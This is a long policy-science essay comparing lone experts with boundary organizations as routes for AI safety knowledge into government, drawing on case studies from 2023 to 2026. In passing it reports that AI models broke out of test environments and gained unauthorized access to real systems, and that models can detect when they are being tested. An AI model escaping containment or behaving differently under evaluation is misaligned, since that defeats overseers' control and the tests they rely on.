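# Individual Experts and Boundary Organizations as Channels for AI Safety Knowledge

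## What is a boundary organization, and how can it be compared with a lone expert?

A boundary organization is a standing body between science and politics that involves people from both sides and is accountable to each. Sociologists and political scientists developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s and have applied it mostly to environmental policy, where governments act on research that they cannot do or check themselves. Advanced AI puts governments in a similar position. A small number of specialists hold much of the knowledge about what the most capable models can do and how they might cause serious harm, and many of these specialists work for the companies that build the models. Ministers, legislators and regulators have to decide what to permit and fund, but few of them can judge a technical claim on its merits.

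Knowledge about AI safety reaches policymakers through two main channels, individual experts and boundary organizations. An individual expert, or lone expert, is a person whose influence on policy rests on their own reputation, knowledge and contacts, regardless of who employs them. Examples include a professor who testifies before a committee and an engineer who resigns from an AI company and talks to the press. In practice the two channels overlap, because organizations recruit well-known people to gain credibility, and policymakers often listen to individual experts because of the institutions they work for. Telling the channels apart requires a clearer idea of what a boundary organization is, which scholars took about sixteen years to develop.

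### Boundary work and boundary objects

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked how scientists persuade other people that science is special, rather than the old philosophical question of what makes it so. Boundary work is drawing and defending the line between what counts as science and what does not. On Gieryn's account, scientists do it by choosing some features of science and presenting them to the public as the ones that matter. They tend to do it when they want to gain authority over a subject that another profession claims, shut out rivals as amateurs or pseudoscientists, or keep politicians from controlling their work.

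Scientists redraw the line between science and non-science to suit the occasion. When the Victorian physicist John Tyndall campaigned for public support of science, he described it as useful empirical fact when competing with the Church, and as abstract theory when competing with practical engineers. In Edinburgh earlier in the same century, the phrenologist George Combe invited audiences to check for themselves whether the shape of a skull revealed a person's character. The anatomists replied that only trained people could judge such claims. Their view prevailed, and Combe never got the university's chair of logic.

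Gieryn's third case is the closest to AI policy. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences reported on whether open scientific publication was helping the Soviet military. When the panel argued against government controls, it sharply distinguished basic university research from the technology that other people make from it. When it reminded legislators why research deserves money, it blurred that distinction. Gieryn does not call this dishonest, since science is both pure and applied. An AI researcher who tells a legislature where the technical findings stop and the policy opinions begin is also doing boundary work, but alone, and nobody else has agreed on where to draw the line.

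People on different sides of such a line can still work together. Star and Griesemer (1989) showed how in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, a history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist with a shipping and sugar inheritance, founded the museum in 1908. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted specimens that would bear on questions about evolution. To get them, he depended on amateur collectors, hired field hands and university administrators, who had their own reasons for taking part. They could cooperate without agreeing on what the museum was for because Grinnell set strict rules for collecting and describing animals, and because they shared what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which several communities can each use for their own purposes while still recognizing them as the same thing. The species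 of birds and mammals and the terrain of California were both boundary objects.

In policy work, the boundary object is usually a document or a model. *Applying gene flow science to environmental policy needs*, a paper on environmental regulation, uses risk assessments as a standard example. Published safety tests of an AI model could serve the same purpose, since researchers can critique the method while a regulator cites the result in a decision.

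### Guston's three criteria

Boundary objects work only as long as people on both sides choose to use them. The political scientist David Guston proposed the boundary organization as a more dependable arrangement. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) defines it as a body that (1) gives people a place, and sometimes a reason, to create and use boundary objects; (2) involves people from both science and politics, along with professionals who mediate between them; and (3) has distinct lines of accountability to each side.

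The last criterion, dual accountability, separates a boundary organization from a conference. It means having to satisfy two sets of principals, here scientists and policymakers, either of whom can withdraw support. Guston and colleagues describe a very small-scale case in the High Plains of the United States, where county educators carry research from the state agricultural colleges to farmers and carry the farmers' questions back. The college employs the educator, but an elected county committee helps set the educator's priorities and can recommend hiring or firing. An educator who ignores the farmers or loses the respect of the college's scientists is in trouble. Only one person holds the job at a time, but a successor inherits the same committee, employer and duties.

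The Health Effects Institute, another of the cases, was created because American carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency did not trust each other's research on exhaust fumes in the late 1970s. Its founders had both sides pay equally, about $3 million each, and put an independent board between the sponsors and the researchers. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, chaired the board, and the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs sat on it. Terry Keating, who wrote up the case, credits their reputations with making the institute credible at once, so this boundary organization initially relied on the standing of individuals. Its sponsors were a regulator and an industry, so it fits only loosely with the third criterion, which refers to scientists and politicians.

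### Why answering to two sides might make a body stable

Guston bases his argument about stability on principal-agent theory, which economists use to analyse contracts. In *Between Politics and Science*, Guston (2000) describes a principal who needs a task done but cannot do it, and so delegates it to an agent. Politicians cannot do research, so they delegate it to scientists, who then know far more about the work than their funders do. The geologist John Wesley Powell made this point to a commission of Congress in 1884, arguing that the law could not directly control research institutions because the researchers had to keep modifying them.

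Unequal information causes problems for a principal both before and after choosing an agent. Beforehand, the principal cannot tell good candidates from bad ones (adverse selection). Guston's example is a patient who prefers a physician with a pleasant, useless elixir to one with an unpleasant cure. Afterward, the agent can cut corners or pursue other aims without the principal noticing (moral hazard). An official who takes advice on AI faces both problems. The most confident expert may not be the best informed, and outsiders struggle to tell whether an adviser's warnings or reassurances come from evidence, a research agenda or an employer's interests. Guston, following the theorist Stephen Turner, notes that patrons who cannot judge the substance rely on personal relations, public statements and tidy accounts. A lone expert depends largely on trust built in these ways.

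A boundary organization is meant to answer to both policymakers and scientists. Policymakers might supply money and access, for example, while scientists supply labour and endorsement. If the staff tilted a finding to please a minister, scientists would stop contributing and the report would lose its authority. The minister would stop paying if the staff studied only what interests scientists. The staff therefore have a continuing reason to satisfy both sides. The minister also gets a check on quality that no minister could carry out personally, because the scientists' continued participation is a sign that the work is sound. Guston and colleagues call the arrangement "almost Madisonian", after the constitutional idea of setting interests against one another. They expect stability to come from responsiveness to outside authorities, whereas older theories of organizations attributed it to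 insulation from them.

All this makes the large assumption that neither side can overrule the other. Sea Grant, a US programme that funds coastal research and advice through universities, had taught schoolteachers in Hawaii about climate change. When the national office changed the education agenda, the Hawaii programme had to stop. Its good local relationships did not protect it, because the national office controlled the budget.

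### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Dual accountability describes how a body is built, and a well-built body can still produce reports that nobody uses. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, proposed that information needs three qualities before it influences decisions:

- **Salience**: the information answers a question that a decision-maker has, in time to be used.
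- **Credibility**: the audience judges the technical content to be sound and the source to be expert and honest.
- **Legitimacy**: the audience judges that the process was fair and took account of those affected.

All of these are judgments by an audience, so they vary with the audience. State officials on the Great Plains may find a geological survey's study of an aquifer credible because it was peer reviewed, while local landowners dismiss it because the geologists do not know the conditions on their land. Most people cannot check the content, so they judge its credibility by how the work was done, who took part, or the record of the organization behind it. Audiences will therefore often accept either a respected individual or an organization with a good record as a substitute for checking the content themselves.

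Cash and colleagues took their evidence from existing research, workshops with practitioners and officials on several continents, and their own comparative case studies of groundwater on the Great Plains, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, international agricultural research, and North Atlantic fisheries. The journal version of the argument, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on crisis communication.

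Groundwater management gives the clearest comparison. In southwest Nebraska, from the 1970s on, a water district manager and a county extension agent brought farmers, state officials and scientists together to model a shrinking aquifer. The farmers and officials chose the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do, and the scientists built the models and kept their own peer review. Several districts in Texas had no such intermediaries. By the late 1990s, their managers were ready to regulate pumping but lacked models that would convince their constituents. The comparison suggests that the intermediaries helped, but Nebraska and Texas also differ in water law and politics.

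One important finding for comparing channels is that each of the three qualities has a threshold, and strength in two does not make up for failure in the third. For example, the governments that had signed the biodiversity convention mostly ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, because they had little interest in the questions it asked.

The other finding is that raising one quality often lowers another. If officials help to frame the questions, the answers become more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has distorted the science. Keeping officials out protects credibility but reduces salience. Wider participation makes a process fairer, but it can shift the questions away from what a particular minister needs to know. These trade-offs can sometimes be avoided. When a forecasting centre in the Pacific islands added local managers' rainfall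 and streamflow records to its El Niño forecasts, the forecasts became both more relevant and more credible.

Cash and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formula for the balance. They also do not say where the thresholds lie, which is a weakness because anyone can explain a failure afterwards by claiming that some threshold was missed.

### Three tests

These ideas lead to three questions that apply to both individuals and institutions. The first is who believes the source, which concerns credibility and legitimacy and needs a separate answer for each audience. The second is what the source depends on. The third is how durable the source's influence is, meaning whether it survives the departure of a person, a change of government or a loss of funding.

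How long an expert or organization lasts is separate from how long their influence does. A law based on one witness's evidence can outlast the witness's career, and an office can keep its budget for years after officials stop reading its reports. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* describes a better outcome in programmes that bring satellite data to water managers. Local partners often came to champion the methods and found regional or national money to keep the services going after the foreign donors left.

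The table gives the answers that the theory would lead one to expect, before any evidence about particular cases.

| Test | Lone expert | Boundary organization |
|---|---|---|
| Who believes the source? | People who respect the expert's record or know the expert personally | People who accept the process and see their own side taking part |
| What does it depend on? | Reputation, contacts, the tolerance of an employer | Money and cooperation from both scientists and policymakers |
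| What remains when a key person goes? | Whatever others have already adopted or written down | Staff, procedures, past reports |
| What remains when the government changes? | The reputation, though perhaps not the access | The mandate, if the new government keeps it |
| What remains when a funder goes? | Often a good deal, since one person is cheap to support | Little, unless another funder steps in |

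A lone expert does better than a boundary organization in some respects. For example, a professor with tenure can go on criticizing a government that has just abolished its advisory body.

A fair comparison also has to compare them on the same job. Clark, Tomich and colleagues (2010), in *Toward a General Theory of Boundary Work*, distinguish advice to a single user who can decide alone from assessment for several users who have to negotiate. A scientific assessment is an organized review, by many experts, of what is known on a question, written for decision-makers. One trusted expert may be enough for a minister with the power to act. The same expert will struggle when twenty governments, or a regulator and the companies it regulates, must accept the same findings, because some of them will ask who chose this person. A private adviser and an international panel may both succeed at their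 different jobs without either being better than the other.

### What falls outside the definition

Campaign groups hire scientists and publish reports that officials read, but they answer to members and donors, and they have usually chosen their goal before the research begins. A company's policy team may know more about the company's AI models than any official, but it answers only to the company. An ordinary ministry can employ hundreds of scientists, but they all report to the same minister. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* accordingly treats scientists inside government agencies as a separate arrangement from boundary organizations. Any of these can still be an intermediary, a person or organization whose job is to connect researchers with decision-makers. Boundary organizations are one kind of intermediary, and the others are often useful.

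A body can have a policy goal and still be a boundary organization. Sea Grant, for example, has a mandate to promote coastal economic growth. Susanne Moser, who studied it for the 1999 workshop, asked how far a boundary organization can have its own goals and remain impartial. Guston's criteria do not settle this question.

Whether think tanks count as boundary organizations is disputed. Many easily meet the first two criteria, since they produce reports that both researchers and officials use, and their staff have often worked in both research and government. They differ in accountability. A think tank that is funded by government contracts and submits its work to academic peer review has something close to dual accountability, whereas one funded by a single donor is accountable only to that donor, however scholarly its reports.

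The literature also uses the term loosely. Some authors speak of boundary spanners, a category that includes individuals as well as organizations, and *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* uses both concepts while acknowledging that they are distinct. Guston and colleagues class the public interest organizations that American scientists founded in the mid-twentieth century as boundary objects, things that each side could use for its own purposes. The strict definition, which requires that both sides be able to withhold something the organization needs, seems better for comparing channels because it keeps the feature that is supposed to make the organization stable.

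### Objections to the concept

The claim that boundary organizations help knowledge reach policy began as a hypothesis. Guston and colleagues described their workshop as "something of a plausibility probe", a search for bodies that fit the criteria, and expressly did not offer it as a formal test. In 2010, Clark and colleagues wrote that most of the evidence still came from case studies of single local or national efforts, largely in simple situations in Europe and North America. They applied the idea to a research programme on tropical forests with sites in the Amazon, the Congo Basin and Southeast Asia. They found the same ingredients as earlier studies (participation by the people affected, accountable governance and boundary objects), but a greater variety of boundary work.

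That adds support from a new setting. But the same few scholars keep appearing as authors, and both the 2000 report and the 2002 paper use the High Plains aquifer as evidence, so the studies are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

A sharper complaint is that the theory is circular. Guston and colleagues let the principals decide whether a boundary organization has succeeded, and then treat its success as the stability of the boundary. On a quick reading, this means that a successful body is one that survives, and that its survival proves its success. But an outsider can observe survival and salience separately. When the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the Health Effects Institute in 1993, it found high-quality research that lacked relevance and timeliness, although the institute had kept its funding for more than a decade. The US Office of Technology Assessment, Guston's own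 illustration of stability, is the opposite case, since Congress abolished it in 1995 despite its reputation for neutral analysis. The circularity can be avoided by recording separately what each audience thought of the advice, what it did with the advice, and how long the body lasted.

Scholars of international relations also question how well the concept applies to international organizations. It developed in the United States, where it is fairly easy to tell politicians from scientists. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* argues that the concept fits international organizations poorly, and that in them science is more likely to become political than politics is to become scientific.

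Clark Miller had described the problem at the 1999 workshop, in a study of the UN climate convention's Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice. The convention requires members to be government representatives with relevant expertise, so each is on both sides of the boundary between science and politics. The delegates mostly acted like a legislative subcommittee, asking other bodies for expert advice and judging it collectively rather than giving advice themselves. They worked by consensus, so any one country could delay decisions. Even the rules for counting greenhouse gas emissions mixed technical choices with political ones. Miller preferred the term "hybrid management" for the continuing work of combining scientific and political judgments, separating them again and deciding which institution should handle what.

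Miller meant this to bring the theory into line with international cases. One can accept it and still ask about accountability, but the principals must be identified anew in each case. For a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the political principal is a large group of governments that disagree with one another, and much depends on which of them could withdraw support and what would happen if they did. Where governments both choose the experts and receive their advice, the two lines of accountability may become one, and Guston's argument would then predict less stability.

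## How does one expert's knowledge of AI risk reach policymakers?

Governments usually set up a boundary organization because they want to hear from it. Officials don't have to listen to an individual expert, who must find another way to reach them. Experts on AI risk have used five routes: they warn the public, testify to legislatures, brief officials in private, take temporary government posts, and resign from AI companies or disclose what happens inside them. What reaches policymakers depends on the route. A public warning conveys little more than that a qualified person is worried, while a temporary post brings the expert's skills and contacts into government.

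An expert's knowledge can lead officials to start discussing a problem, which is called agenda-setting, or it can change the text of a rule. A senator quoting a scientist in a speech is evidence only of agenda-setting, and so is most of the evidence that experts influence policy on AI risk.

### Timing and networks

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on US health and transport policy. Policy entrepreneurs, in his account, spend their own time, money or reputation promoting a proposal in the hope of some later return, such as seeing it adopted. They succeed when a "policy window" opens, which requires that officials recognize a problem, a workable proposal exists and the political mood favours action, all at the same time. Windows close quickly, so the entrepreneur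 needs a proposal ready beforehand.

Kingdon also found that presidents, prominent legislators and other highly visible people have the most effect on which subjects get attention. Academics, civil servants and congressional staff, who work out of sight, have more effect on the options that officials consider. Fame may therefore help a scientist get AI risk onto the agenda but do little to shape the content of policy, because less visible people do the drafting.

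In a 1992 article, the political scientist Peter Haas introduced the idea of epistemic communities to explain why networks matter. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognized expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Officials turn to these networks when a problem is new and uncertain, and the networks' influence lasts longest where members take government jobs. In an earlier study of pollution in the Mediterranean, Haas found that governments that had given ecologists official posts became the strongest supporters of the regional clean-up plan.

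AI safety researchers only partly fit the definition. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a conference paper that maps who publishes with whom in the field, found that researchers with mixed credentials connect universities with AI firms. The researchers therefore form a network with a shared concern, but they disagree on the remedy, since some want licensing and others want a halt to development. Prominent AI researchers outside the network, such as Yann LeCun, reject the concern altogether. On Haas's account, such a network should find it easier to raise the subject than to settle what the law should say.

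### Warning the public

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in early May 2023. Hinton wrote on Twitter that leaving made it possible to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. In the interviews that followed, Hinton explained the worry clearly but offered few proposals and admitted to not having a solution.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organization in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement worked as a boundary object because it did not mention regulation, so people who disagreed about regulation could sign it. The Center drafted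 it and collected the signatures, so it was not purely the work of individuals.

The clearest response came from Britain. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promptly assured the public that the government was looking at the risk, and on 7 June he announced that the UK would host a global summit on AI safety. But the government had already announced a £100 million expert taskforce in April, before Hinton left Google, and Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies on 24 May. The warnings, which contained no rule that anyone could adopt, can at most have sped up a government that was already acting and made extinction more central to the discussion.

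### Testifying to a legislature

Testimony is more demanding than a public warning because legislators ask what they should do. On 25 July 2023, Bengio testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Russell's proposals included a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine, an off-switch that must operate if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself, and the recall of systems that break the rules.

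The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for AI legislation on 8 September. It proposed licences for companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, and an independent body to oversee them. The expert's ideas may have reached the framework within six weeks, but Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the same subcommittee for a licensing agency in May, so the licensing idea had at least one other source, in industry. The framework never became law. In September 2026 the same two senators were still pressing their leaders for a vote on an AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

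Testimony leaves a public record that legislators can use later, when they have an opportunity to act. Two of the proposals before Congress in 2026 were for a "kill switch", much like the off-switch Russell had described three years earlier. Russell may not have been the source, since the idea is old and many people had suggested it.

### Briefing officials in private

In a private briefing, an expert can speak frankly, answer the official's own questions and return for further meetings. Private briefings are also the hardest route to trace, because there is usually no public record of what was said. The best account comes from an advocate, the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, who argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that most of the world's influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. The writer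 estimates that at least a third of the policymakers they had met at international forums did not know that serious people consider it a big problem. These are personal impressions from someone who openly declares an interest in the conclusion, but few other people have attended such meetings.

The same essay argues that a single meeting is unlikely to achieve much. It draws on research into doorstep political canvassing, in which ten-minute conversations moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small shift. A half-hour with a minister's chief of staff should not be expected to do much better. The essay instead recommends that several independent people repeat the message, which is closer to Haas's network than to one brilliant adviser.

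Experts may find it easier to reach officials than to stay in regular contact with them. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent questionnaires to twelve senior decision-makers in government, business, universities and civil society. Many were relatively easy to reach, but few dealt regularly with interest groups outside their own institution. Twelve people are too few to generalize from, and the study covered their use of influence in general rather than advice about catastrophic risk.

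### Taking a temporary government post

In the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, outside specialists joined the government instead of advising it from a distance. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an investor in AI start-ups whose April 2023 essay in the *Financial Times* called for a slower race towards very powerful AI. The government appointed him in June, so in this case a public warning led to a post. According to the Taskforce's first progress report, published that September, the department had just one full-time researcher on the most advanced AI when he arrived. Hogarth recruited researchers from universities and companies, partnered with specialist organizations and set up an advisory board that included Bengio, who went on to chair international assessments of AI.

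The specialists brought practical knowledge of how to test a model for dangerous abilities, whom to hire, and what to ask a company for. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the Taskforce's staff demonstrated risks to the visiting delegations. The summit's declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed, acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm from the most capable models. Diplomats negotiated the wording, and it is unknown how much the demonstrations influenced it. A more certain result is that Sunak's government turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI safety institute the same month.

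Of the five routes, this one has the strongest evidence of an effect beyond setting the agenda, though it changed what a government could do, not what companies had to do. It also depended on an invitation. The government had already decided to spend the money, and Hogarth and the recruits determined how to spend it well. This route's success moved the experts' knowledge from individuals into an organization.

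### Leaving a company, or disclosing what happens inside it

People who work at AI companies know things that outsiders do not, and giving up a well-paid job to talk about them is a sign of sincerity. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI responded with public reassurances about safety (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the same spring, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at the company on people who tried to publish research about risk.

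The most definite result of that year came from a narrower disclosure. Kokotajlo had refused to sign an exit agreement that barred former staff from criticizing OpenAI, at the risk of losing valuable equity. After the news site *Vox* published the terms, OpenAI dropped the clause and released former employees from it. The disclosure changed the content of a company's own rules, but not the law. It concerned a document that OpenAI could not deny existed and could change at once.

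Jacob Coxon made much broader claims when resigning from Anthropic. Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, the last four months at Anthropic, announced the resignation on X on 8 September 2026. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported the main allegation, that the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety and were "gambling with our lives". Coxon also wrote that senior people in the industry privately expressed fears that they toned down for the press. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

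Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, as The Next Web reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. This corroboration is probably one reason why the warning carried further than earlier, similar ones. Haas would expect such support from a network, and it counters the suspicion that a departing employee has a grievance.

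Neither company replied at first to the Associated Press. Within days, however, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026). They had conceded much of the general complaint, but their statements did not bind any of the companies to a particular rule, and a coordinated slowdown still faced several obstacles.

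The post quickly affected discussion in Congress. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI. A bipartisan safety bill seemed likely to appear in the Senate within a week. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that Senate negotiators were considering whether to make AI companies show that they were taking reasonable precautions.

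The bill then stalled. The House had four days left in session before a six-week recess and the November elections, and its Republican leaders gave no sign of urgency. By 29 September the Senate talks were at a standstill. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said the parties still had no agreement on the bill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Late that month President Trump, who had called fears about AI a "hoax", signed an agreement under which companies would take voluntary steps.

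Kingdon's theory describes this case well. Coxon presented a vivid problem when the mood among top political leaders was hostile and almost no time was left to act. Several proposals were competing, and none had been agreed on. Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, criticized Coxon for not saying what people should do about the danger.

Other events also contributed to the concern. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to the two companies and called for hearings, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. The bill that seemed a week away on 10 September must have been in preparation before Coxon's posts. The resignation drew attention to work that was already under way, but there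 is no evidence that it changed the bill's text.

Coxon spoke at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October. The Council also questioned other former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The session lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Coxon told the Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. The companies' representatives said that they were focused on safety, and Logan Graham of Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation". The Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, had invited Coxon while members were already considering a package of bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). One of the proposals would give whistleblowers a share of the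 fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. The hearing can be traced at least in part to Coxon's resignation, but the bills came before it.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, made a different kind of allegation when resigning after three and a half years. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, Robinson argued that the company's culture was broken because it rushed from launch to launch, and that AI firms needed the rigour of nuclear plants. Robinson also argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", in a passage that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduced from press coverage. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, as The News International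 reported in *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

Robinson knew more than Coxon about how a company decides that a model is safe to release, so a regulator drafting rules on safety reports could learn more from Robinson. Robinson's essay attracted less attention and is not known to have led to any hearing, bill or rule. The New York hearing took place two days later, but the Council had already arranged it, and Robinson was not among the whistleblowers it had announced.

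### Evidence for agenda and for content

The best measure of AI risk's place on the political agenda is the number of politicians who discuss it. According to the CeSIA essay, 40 current members of Congress have publicly discussed loss of control of AI or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), up from a handful in early 2023. That is only 7% of Congress, and the writer counts about three who would push for safety even if it hurt them politically. Experts did not cause all of the rise, since legislators would have talked about AI more anyway after ChatGPT came into general use and after the escapes of the summer of 2026.

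Showing that an expert changed a policy's content would require a provision that was absent before the expert spoke, appeared afterwards, and had no other likely source. None of the federal cases meets that standard. Licensing in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework comes closest, but Altman had already asked for it. The expert letters on California's AI bills are a more promising place to look because the experts were responding to a specific text.

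Congress passes few laws on AI, regardless of who advises it. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) counts more than 150 AI bills in one recent Congress, none of which became law. With so few laws to examine, finding no sign of influence in their text is only weak evidence that experts have none. Some of that influence would be invisible anyway, because drafting happens in private and staff have no reason to record which sentences came from a briefing.

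### What individuals do better, and what it costs

An individual's clearest advantage is speed. Coxon's post led members of Congress to propose bills within three days, and no organization that has to consult its members could have moved that fast. Individuals can also speak more bluntly. The CeSIA essay describes a joint submission to an international consultation from about ten civil society groups, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI. The final text named no specific risk because the drafters feared that officials would stop reading, and CeSIA declined to sign it. Organizations that want a blunt message sometimes invite an individual to deliver it. The essay reports that at a side event at one of the AI summits, a researcher who puts the chance of doom at 99.999% left some policymakers shaken.

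When experts speak without agreed wording, though, nobody else has checked what they say. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company and supported each other in public, but one thinks humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI, and the other puts the chance of extinction above 10%. These estimates are about different events, and an official who hears both on the news can't easily tell what experts as a group believe.

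Insiders have knowledge that outside bodies cannot easily get, but its value varies. Coxon told reporters that models can now detect when researchers are testing them, which matters to anyone designing a safety test, but AI companies had already published findings about it. Coxon's newer information was that colleagues were privately afraid, which Hubinger confirmed within hours. Robinson's knowledge of how OpenAI prepares its launches was probably harder to find elsewhere. In both cases, legislators have to take much of the account on trust because the companies own the documents that would settle the matter.

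Who gets heard depends heavily on fame. Coxon was little known before September 2026 and became prominent because the post spread. Others had made the same argument for years, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. When a message spreads to 100 million people, that shows it holds attention well, but not that it describes the evidence accurately.

Access and funding also affect which experts policymakers hear from. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory quoted in the CeSIA essay. An academic with relevant knowledge may therefore never get a meeting. Resignation is an option only for people who can afford to lose their job. Coxon gave up equity in Anthropic, which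 makes the warning more believable, but colleagues who shared those worries and had a mortgage to pay may well have stayed silent.

Finally, an individual expert has no duty to present the evidence on the other side. Some decision-makers impose that duty themselves. One senator questioned by Mackenzie and colleagues, who spoke to twelve people, asks every interest group who disagrees with it and why, and discounts the group's view if it left out a major objection. Others stop listening. A senior House Democrat told Axios that people who come with "extreme predictions" usually damage their own credibility, and thought Coxon was wrong. But the lawmaker supported a select committee on AI because its staff could learn the subject for members who had no time to.

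## When do people believe an individual expert?

Researchers have tested the House Democrat's view that extreme predictions damage a speaker's credibility, mostly in experiments about climate scientists. In most of these experiments, participants read a short text by or about a scientist, usually fictional. Researchers randomly assign each participant a version in which the scientist keeps to the findings, recommends a policy or joins a protest. Participants then rate the scientist, and the difference between the groups' average ratings is the effect of speaking out.

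### How researchers measure credibility

Credibility in these studies has three parts. Perceived expertise is whether the audience thinks the speaker knows the subject, integrity is whether the speaker seems honest, and goodwill, which some psychologists call benevolence, is whether the speaker seems to care about other people's interests. Many researchers take their questions from a list of 18 items that James McCroskey and Jason Teven published in 1999. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) used nine of them. Respondents rated a scientist on a seven-point scale for expertise (expert, competent, intelligent), integrity (trustworthy, honest, sincere) and goodwill (sensitive, concerned about society, caring towards society), and the credibility score was the average of the nine ratings.

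Expertise seems to matter most. In *'Follow the science'*, British and American respondents judged imaginary scientists who differed in eight attributes. Describing a scientist's work as high rather than low quality raised trust by 27 percentage points, compared with 14 points for describing the scientist as in touch with ordinary life. But the respondents were told how good the work was, which a minister listening to an AI researcher has to guess.

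People do not always judge the three parts separately. In *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, Post and Bienzeisler (2024) used a nine-item scale in three German policy disputes and found that answers to the items were correlated, as if each respondent had formed one general impression. They suspect that controversy changes how people judge a source. If so, scientific prizes give an expert limited protection, because a listener who dislikes the recommendation may rate the expert lower on everything, including expertise.

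### What advocacy costs

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in 2014 and published it in 2017. They showed 1,235 American adults a biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, described as either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist, and one of six Facebook posts. According to Jacobs in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, the posts included a bare finding about carbon dioxide, a discussion of risks, a comparison of two policies, a general call for action and the endorsement of a particular policy. Wilson's credibility did not fall when he called for limits on emissions from power plants. Only the post in favour of building nuclear plants lowered it, and only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. Trust in climate scientists as a group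 held steady.

This reassured many scientists, but the study was an easy test. One of Kotcher's co-authors pointed out in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that Wilson never said anything partisan and looked like the stereotype of a scientist, an older white man. Conservatives rated him lower whether or not he advocated anything. Taylor & Francis' *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reported that Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, warned colleagues not to take it as permission to say whatever they want.

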